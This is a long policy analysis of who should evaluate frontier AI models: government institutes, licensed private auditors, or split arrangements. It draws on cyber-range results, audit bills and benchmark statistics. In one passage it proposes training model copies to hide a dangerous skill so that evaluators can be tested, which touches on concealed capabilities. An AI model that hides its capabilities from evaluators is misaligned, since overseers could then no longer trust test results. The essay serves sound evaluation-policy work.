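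The study has serious limits, most of which Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Its nine cases are too few for much statistical analysis. More importantly, they recorded who does the auditing but didn't measure whether it works. They assume a system is effective when the auditor's strengths match the industry's needs. Historical accident also shapes who audits what, so an arrangement may be common without being good.

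The scores for AI are also extremely uncertain. Averaged over all the factors in the study, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86. Cybersecurity for defence contractors scores 1.86 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Two people could both follow the three steps correctly and still disagree about who should test AI, if one thinks it is about as risky as defence contractors' cybersecurity and the other thinks it is riskier than nuclear cybersecurity. The study dates from 2024, and government testers have since produced a good deal of evidence about how dangerous the models are, at least in hacking.

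### What CAISI has tested

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST said they built on voluntary commitments that developers had made to the Biden administration. The institute's successor, CAISI, renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's policies and in May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release.

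By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as ExecutiveGov reported. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which matters because testers learn little from a refusal about what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI too, and wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that government expertise helps it anticipate risks to national security. Although a company has reasons to be polite about a government that tests its products, Microsoft was not required to sign.

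The public record is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Most of the assessments of individual models on NIST's list cover Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai and one from Moonshot AI.

CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, 22 days after the model came out. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested for comparison, but that it may resist hijacking better than other Chinese models that anyone can download.

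That work was useful and fast, but a competent private evaluator could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and done much of it. The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence for government testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and compared Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards were off. An outside evaluator would have needed the developers' cooperation to make that comparison.

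One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks based on known flaws in a web browser. Carnegie Mellon University wrote the test, and two governments ran it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. It has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten. The range has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so a success shows only that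 a model can break into a small, badly protected network.

### Britain's Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute had been building up to tests like these since November 2023. In an early account of its work, it said it had hired one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, reported results for four language models and run several tests before models were released. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, so the institute needed a harder test.

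UK AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute built it with SpecterOps, a private security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the usual rules of good defence, and the builders didn't plant a way in, so a model had to find a weakness they hadn't intended.

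UK AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always get in. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the gap between either Astra model and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

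UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe what ordinary users can do. The simulated company also had no security team, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute still called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. The models may be more skilled than the test showed, but they wouldn't necessarily do as well against a real company whose staff were watching.

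Zero Energy is probably the best example of what a government tester can do. The institute could consult a national security agency, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards from 10 to 13 November, before the public could use it. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its label for a very high level of hacking ability. The test also showed that even specialists can badly misjudge progress. Britain's AI minister said the government hadn't expected any model to solve the range until 2027.

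But private evaluators are doing similar work. One of them, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware as well as in simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the "elite" group above that. On a test of complete attacks, average success rose from 27% to 59%. UK AISI found the same jump between these two models. Irregular's graded tasks can still measure the next jump, whereas a UK AISI range that the models beat every time cannot. A government that insisted on doing all such testing itself would lose this second opinion.

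### NIST as host for other people's tests

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which outsiders supply the test and the government runs the models. This reverses the arrangement in which a government sets the benchmark and outsiders run it.

Suppose a genetics institute has thousands of unpublished images and wants to know which AI model reads them best. If it gave developers the images, the images could end up in training data. The developers may not want to give the institute their models. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the institute gives NIST the images and a task, the developers give NIST their models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring. It posts the scores, with a measure of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard. On the AITE page, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified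 information", an American category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

The first three tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's launch notice. The programme started with these three tests and results from one model. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases:

1. Accept very few new tests and models, and practise working with outsiders.
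2. Accept a small number, and widen the range of tasks and methods.
3. Accept a large number, and scale up.
4. Keep growing, and adapt the tests to new needs.

AITE is in the first phase. The later phases have no dates because they depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST eventually wants a fully automated system with hundreds of tasks.

The government's main contribution here is neutrality. NIST intends to act as a neutral third party, which both sides might trust with things they wouldn't give each other. This could also help with benchmarks like DualChem. If Scale AI, which organised the writing of the questions, gave them to a neutral host, it would no longer run the test itself. The questions could still leak before the handover.

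AITE is too small to judge yet. It also measures how useful models are at particular jobs, so it offers little evidence about who should run tests for weapons or hacking. Developers take part voluntarily, and one that expects an embarrassing score can stay away. NIST itself warns that a model's results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

### Security clearances

Private evaluators can hold security clearances and work with classified material, as defence contractors already do. This weakens the argument that only governments can run secret tests. Stein and colleagues themselves suggest requiring clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, which would make little sense if only officials could do them.

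CAISI's record doesn't refute this objection, because CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations. NIST says it works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies on methods, but people without access to secrets could have produced most of what the public knows about its testing.

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. An agency still has to decide to share them, and the evaluator needs secure premises and computers. Foreign staff usually can't get a clearance, so an evaluator whose advantage came from hiring the best people from any country would lose part of that advantage on classified work. Each extra organisation that holds the material is another place it can leak from. That is a good reason to keep a test built around detailed weapon instructions inside one government team. The risk is smaller for most hacking tests, so a second, cleared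 evaluator would be worth having.

An evaluator that the government clears, chooses, pays and supplies with secrets is close to being part of the government. Such a firm may pay better and hire faster than the government, but it keeps the expertise when the contract ends. UK AISI found a sensible compromise for Zero Energy when it used SpecterOps's skills to build the range but ran the models itself.

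## The case for licensed private evaluators that choose their own tests

A government could also let private evaluators both write and run the tests. It would set a goal, such as preventing AI models from helping people make biological weapons, and license evaluators that can show they know how to check whether models meet it. Developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, and each evaluator would choose its own tests.

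### Regulatory markets

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two problems with how governments regulate AI now.

They call the first a "technical deficit". Legislators can't write rules detailed enough for engineers to apply, or revise them as fast as AI changes, so they usually leave the details to industry standards bodies, which often don't supply them either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to adopt goals such as fairness but lets the company decide what fairness means and how to measure it.

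The second problem arises when standards bodies do get specific. Engineers who mostly work for the affected companies end up settling political questions, which creates a "democratic deficit". People disagree about what makes hiring software fair, whereas everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions, so nobody minded when a private institute wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, get a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies that build or use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The government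 audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark would give the private regulators authority over their clients, including the power to impose requirements and collect fines.

With the invented government chemistry benchmark, every evaluator puts the same 70 questions to every model. In a regulatory market, the government would require only that a model not give amateurs substantial help with making toxic chemicals. Officials would judge the evaluators, who would each choose how to test the models. One might write its own questions, while another might run an uplift study with volunteers.

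Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators checking whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one convenes jury-like panels of ordinary people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, which avoids a separate inspection in each. A shared benchmark could provide the same benefit only if governments agreed on it.

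The proposal's example for advanced AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It then appoints experts to judge license applicants against the general principle that a company's work must justify "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model won't help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence, and they add further requirements or specific numbers as they see more applicants.

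*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposes giving private bodies even more responsibility. They would develop the technical standards as well as the evaluations and audits, and would compete to find better ways of governing AI, partly by using AI themselves.

### Why let a market choose the tests

Fixed tests quickly become outdated as models improve. Hadfield and Clark released the first version of their article a few months after GPT-2 came out, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5 by the time a law journal published it. Britain's Zero Energy hacking test is already so easy that it can't distinguish the best models from one another.

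Private tests also become outdated, and a government can replace an old benchmark, but licensing can penalize an evaluator for falling behind, while an agency that owns an outdated benchmark faces no such penalty. Under the federal bill described below, an applicant for a licence must explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and it loses the licence if they become obsolete.

A variety of tests might also make cheating harder, because a developer can train a model to pass one famous benchmark more easily than a dozen unfamiliar ones. But each developer would choose its own evaluator, so it would only need to prepare for that evaluator's tests. The variety would protect the public much better if a second evaluator, one the developer hadn't picked, also had to test the model.

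Hadfield and Clark care most about investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that engineers on government salaries would have the incentives or support to invent such tools. A law that forces developers to buy evaluations would create paying customers, which would attract investors and perhaps engineers from the developers themselves. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives in such a market, raises the possibility that existing institutions would instead divide most of the work among themselves.

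It's less clear that competition would improve the tests. In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the nonprofit Fathom predicts a "race to the top" among evaluators. But Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence is supposed to guarantee their quality. In that case, the cheapest evaluator that meets the minimum standard should win the most business. Evaluators would pay for better tests only if the tests saved money, the government kept raising the minimum, or someone else, such as an insurer, demanded more. They might even fall below the minimum when officials aren't watching, as evaluators in other industries have done to win clients.

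The market for testing the most advanced models would also be very small. If three evaluators shared six developers equally, losing one client would halve an evaluator's income, giving it a strong reason to avoid reporting bad results. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition may fail where there are few companies to regulate, and they suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. But easier switching would help developers leave evaluators that are strict as well as those that are expensive.

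### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, which takes no money from AI companies, promotes a version of this idea in which governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check that AI products are safe and secure. An IVO has a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators because it doesn't necessarily make rules or collect fines.

Developers might submit to verification even if the law didn't require it. Fathom suggests three possible rewards: an advantage over competitors, insurance coverage, and legal certainty, including some protection from lawsuits. The last is the most controversial, because people harmed by a verified model could find it harder to get compensation. If the IVO's tests were poor, the developer would gain legal protection without making its model any safer.

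In February 2026, Fathom held a workshop on IVOs in Paris, which Hadfield opened. Panellists complained that evaluators typically test a model with a handful of prompts, while some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. An IVO that chose its own methods could start testing long conversations without waiting for a government to revise its benchmark.

The same panellists admitted that the market hasn't yet appeared at scale. Developers have little demand for independent checks, and venture capitalists hesitate to fund evaluators until they see that the business can grow, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on private investment. A legal mandate would probably create enough demand, but evaluators' income would then depend on legislators keeping the mandate.

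### State laws

Three American states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills, so it has an interest in presenting the laws as important.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The act also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Each developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it annually. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor's finding that the company followed it doesn't necessarily mean the model is safe.

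California enacted two measures on AI auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration alone is much weaker than the licence Hadfield and Clark propose, which an evaluator would get only by showing that its methods work. How strict California's system becomes will depend mostly on the working groups.

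Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission on technology to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, so legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### The federal draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is much closer to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put it forward as a discussion draft in June. Its audit rules would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

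Section 102 would put CAISI, the federal testing centre, in charge of licensing IVOs. It authorises $100 million a year for three years and lets CAISI charge IVOs and large developers fees. Under section 112, an applicant submits a plan listing the benchmarks and other methods it proposes to use. CAISI's director can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The director can set up expert panels to advise on this, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest.

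Each large developer must then hire a licensed IVO and undergo an audit every six months. The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to tell CAISI.

An unfavorable report would have few automatic consequences. The draft sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, for a developer that doesn't hire an IVO, blocks its access, fails to keep records or file its response to the audit, or makes misleading statements in that response. Under section 111, a developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a similar fine. But the listed fines don't cover a developer that follows a framework the IVO considers inadequate and ignores the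 IVO's advice. CAISI could write regulations that make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances, and how strict the system is would depend heavily on whether it did.

The draft also protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have audited. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a high legal standard, and an IVO that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of it. Hadfield and Clark treat the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, partly because the law shielded those agencies from liability for their errors. The agencies' ratings also had no formal government oversight, whereas an IVO could lose its licence. But if only three IVOs existed, revoking one licence might leave a third of developers without an auditor, so officials would hesitate to revoke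 it.

Hadfield and Clark also warn about oversight budgets. America's aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work, and government inspectors reported before the two fatal 737 MAX crashes that the regulator's supervision was inadequate. CAISI's $100 million would have to cover licensing IVOs as well as all its other duties. The IVO system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. During those three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could override parts of the Illinois law.

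### What developers have agreed to

Leading developers have accepted outside checks in principle, as long as they choose who does the checking. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord calls for four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

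The Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Clark's work on regulatory markets suggests that at least some people at Anthropic would go further and make outside regulation compulsory. The Accord commits OpenAI and Google to hiring an auditor, but not to accepting one licensed by the government.

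The dates came later, on 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. They are also to announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

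These dates put the auditor's appointment a month before the minimum standards it will presumably use. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive its first audit report much later.

The table compares the Accord with the federal draft.

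| | Federal draft | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Congress defines the goal, the developer writes its safety framework, and the IVO proposes tests for CAISI's approval | The companies, which promise to meet regularly to agree on standards |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The company |
| Who pays | The developer | The company |
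| Who sees the report | CAISI, and any state attorney general who asks to; the public gets only summaries of findings across audits | The committee of the company's board |
| What follows a failure | Possible fines for obstruction, false statements or breaking the developer's own framework | The company promises to fix the problem |

Neither arrangement lets customers read the full audits, so evaluators would struggle to win business through a reputation for strictness, which is one way competition might have improved the tests. Illinois's publication rules could help if they make enough of each audit public for readers to compare auditors.

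### Can a government license against an outcome?

The case for a regulatory market depends on the government being able to define an outcome precisely enough to judge evaluators by it, without writing a test. This is fairly easy for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough that officials can count them and see whether one evaluator's clients have too many.

Catastrophes are too rare for this. The U.S. House draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in certain ways to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

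Suppose one IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, and another estimates 1 in 100. Even if the second IVO is right, there is a 97% chance that no such catastrophe will occur during the three years the audit system would last (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). So CAISI would learn almost nothing from the IVOs' records about which one to trust.

The definition also leaves open the political question of how many expected deaths would be acceptable in exchange for, say, faster cancer research. Hadfield and Clark proposed regulatory markets so that accountable governments would make such trade-offs, but under this draft the IVO that designs the assessment and the official who approves it would make much of the decision.

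A government could instead state the outcome as a number, as does a Chinese chatbot standard that Hadfield and Clark describe. Each developer must build a bank of at least 500 questions its model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. With 500 questions of each kind, that allows up to 25 mistakes on each.

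The 95% requirement is precise, but developers compile the questions, so a developer that writes obvious questions will pass more easily than one that writes subtle ones. For 95% to mean the same thing for every developer, the government would have to write the questions or check each developer's, which would bring it back to something very like a government benchmark.

So for catastrophic risks, the premise is only half true. A government can describe the harm it wants to prevent, but it can't judge an evaluator without examining its tests. The federal draft therefore requires CAISI's director to approve every element of an applicant's plan, which will be difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little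 agreement about the key risks.

Hadfield and Clark argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. But only about half a dozen American companies build the most advanced models, so a government that licensed five evaluators would have nearly as many organisations to supervise as before. Licensing might still save the government work, because reviewing a test takes less effort than writing and running one.

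### Evidence in place of scores

Supporters can reply that a government doesn't need a precise score to issue a licence or review an audit. It can ask the evaluator for its evidence: how it thinks the harm could occur, why its tests would detect the danger, how hard it tried to get the model to misbehave, and what the developer refused to show it. Experts can weigh such evidence even if every evaluator uses a different method. The federal draft already partly takes this approach. An IVO's report must describe its methods, the materials it reviewed and any limits on its access, and a senior staff member must sign it.

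Suppose an evaluator reports that 12 amateurs tried to plan how to make a toxic chemical with a model's help, and all failed. A review panel wouldn't need an official pass mark to see the weakness in this result. Even if the true success rate were 22%, all 12 would fail about 5% of the time, so the study can't rule out a substantial danger. The panel could ask for more volunteers. If 60 tried and all failed, a true success rate above about 5% would be unlikely (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The panel would still have to decide whether 5% was acceptable, but it would be debating the danger itself instead of a score on a set of questions.

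This kind of evidence is harder to compare than scores. A buyer choosing between two models couldn't rank them if one came with a study of amateurs and the other with a report on attempts to break its safeguards. Developers would also find it harder to predict what would satisfy the panel, at least until it had decided enough cases to show a pattern. And the panel could mistake a well-written report for a thorough investigation.

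Officials could guard against that last mistake by testing the evaluators. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for drones, in which a government might test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into software the regulator had approved. For AI, a government testing centre could take ten copies of a model, train some of them to have a dangerous skill and hide it, and ask each applicant to identify those copies. An evaluator that missed most of them shouldn't get a licence, even if its plan looked impressive.

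This would give the government a number to base licences on while leaving evaluators free to use any method they liked. But the government would still have to write a test, keep it secret and replace it as models improved. The testing centre would also need staff who know how to hide a skill in a model, and they would be hard to hire because developers and evaluators want them too.

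## Can writing a test be separated from running it?

A government that sets a benchmark for others to run assumes they will get roughly the score it would have measured itself. If two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same questions, whoever runs the test partly decides what it measures. Governments that test in-house and licensed evaluators that write their own tests avoid this problem because the same body writes and runs the test.

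### Where the boundary blurs

Ideally a test is what Thurnherr and colleagues call "model neutral", so its writers never need to see the model it will be run on. But elicitation often works by trial and error on one model, and a prompt that gets the best chemistry answers from that model may work poorly on another. Writers who include a prompt with their questions have fitted the test to the models they had at the time, but if they leave it out, the evaluator has to write part of the test.

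Trial and error also requires access to the model. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, criminals will be able to retrain it, so Thurnherr and colleagues think the people writing a misuse test need to be able to retrain it too. They think this sometimes applies to models the developer means to keep private, because the weights could leak. If different teams wrote and ran the test, a developer nervous about outsiders before a launch would have to give both teams access.

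Evaluators need to know how a test was built to judge its scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Those five models will look worse on it than an equally good new model. An evaluator who received the questions without knowing how they were chosen could easily report that the new model was better.

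In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' flaws for the European Commission's research centre and found that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a dataset was made. A government can fix this fairly easily by refusing to pay for a benchmark without documentation. Elicitation is a harder problem because it changes the score.

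### A 200-question benchmark with a pass mark

Suppose a government commissions 200 questions and announces that any model scoring 65% or more needs extra safeguards. For a model whose true success rate is 60%, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. That model would reach 65% about 8% of the time through luck in which questions the writers chose. The government would need about 550 questions to bring that chance below 1%.

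Elicitation makes this worse because it uses up questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the international network of government testing bodies, suggests as a starting point that evaluators set aside 20–30% of the questions for the final score and tune their prompts on the rest. That leaves 40 to 60 of the 200 questions for the score. With 60 questions, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the same model would reach the 65% mark about a quarter of the time. The government could order extra questions for tuning, but it has to know how the evaluators will work before it can decide how many to buy.

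The number of attempts can affect a model's score far more than luck. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@5, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a benchmark of such tasks, the model would score 30% with one attempt, well below the pass mark, and 83% with five.

Officials can't convert one score into the other afterwards. A different model might score 30% by always solving the same 30% of tasks and never solving the rest, in which case five attempts would still give 30%. Real models fall between these extremes. In an exercise described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models each tried 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts but not others on 57% of the puzzles, and the other did so on 49%.

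The right number of attempts depends on the harm. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, so five attempts, or even fifty, may be a fair test. A parent asking for a dose of medicine can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so only the first answer counts. Choosing the number of attempts is a judgment about risk, much like choosing the questions. The same is true of the tools and the computing budget, so a government would have to set all of these, as well as the questions, to fix what the test measures.

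### What happened when different teams ran the same tests

Government institutes have checked how much this matters. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks, including a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

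The teams shared their code and logs and found that the gap came from how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Fixing this bug raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%. Singapore found it only because two other teams had run the same test, so an evaluator working alone might have published the lower score.

The three teams deliberately prompted the model differently on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it scored 82.7. No team made a mistake, but with a pass mark of 80 the model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two.

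Evaluators have many more choices to make when models act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and databases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. The institutes agreed on 12 tasks, such as handling a refund without revealing the company's private notes about the customer. They also agreed on the scoring criteria, the three models to test and a fourth model to grade them. Each institute then built its own software and ran every task ten times on each model. The table gives the results for the six tasks that Singapore designed, so each percentage comes from 60 runs.

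| | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, Korea's software | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's software | Fully correct and safe, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Model B ranked first for fully correct runs with Singapore's software and last with Korea's. Its score was 23 points lower with Korea's, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, which probably wasn't luck. Model B handled sensitive data safely in nearly every run in both countries, so almost all of the drop came from failing to finish the job properly. Models A and C had nearly the same combined score for safety and completion in both countries, so adding a fixed number of points to Korea's scores wouldn't correct for the difference.

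The institutes deliberately used different software, and they didn't isolate which difference mattered. In Singapore's version, a simulated customer talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the customer anything. Some tools also worked differently. Each institute could run the other's complete software on Model B to show whether a shared package removes the gap.

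Seah and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Nine members of the network took part in their exercise, and its hacking half varied one setting at a time on two models. Most changes had little effect. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the main programming tools lowered scores only slightly because the models worked around the loss, although on one benchmark this multiplied their token use by 13 in one case and 120 in the other. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and hardly affected the other.

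Changing the prompt had no significant effect overall, but one model's average on the 79 puzzles fell from 67.5% to 62% with a different prompt. If the pass mark were 65%, the choice of prompt could decide whether a model passed. Seah and colleagues also tested only two openly released models, and they warn that a low budget could hide more of what a stronger model can do.

More worryingly, they used a keyword search and found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. One puzzle told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the testers' virtual machine couldn't reach. The test writer caused the first fault and the testers probably caused the second, but both show up only as a lower score. When one organisation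 writes a test and another runs it, somebody has to read the logs closely enough to tell these faults apart, and each organisation has an incentive to blame the other.

### How long a commissioned test lasts

Even a perfectly specified test becomes less useful over time, partly because running it can expose its questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. A student forgets most of the SAT's questions, but an evaluator testing a private model has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could log it and later train on it. After one round of testing on six developers' models, all six developers have received the whole benchmark. A contract can forbid them to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that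 they comply. NIST's AITE programme, which tests models on what Defense One (2026) describes as blind data, reduces this risk by having developers bring their models to the data.

Contamination can greatly inflate scores. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Wohnig and colleagues cite another in which researchers hid answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, and GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57% of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap in the first test, even with so few problems, though GPT-4 is an old model.

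Sharing a test among several evaluators makes its questions more likely to leak. A government that wants evaluators to check one another's scores therefore has to accept that the questions will be usable for less time, or pay for more of them.

Benchmarks also become saturated when every model scores near the top. GLUE, an early language benchmark, became saturated in less than a year, according to Truong and colleagues. The government teams in the 2024 pilot knew that GSM8K was probably saturated but used it anyway because they were studying their own methods. Saturation makes the runner's choices more important, because a small difference in software can affect scores more than any remaining difference between models. In the pilot, Singapore's bug lowered the model's score by 6.3 points, while the corrected score was only 3.8 points short of perfect.

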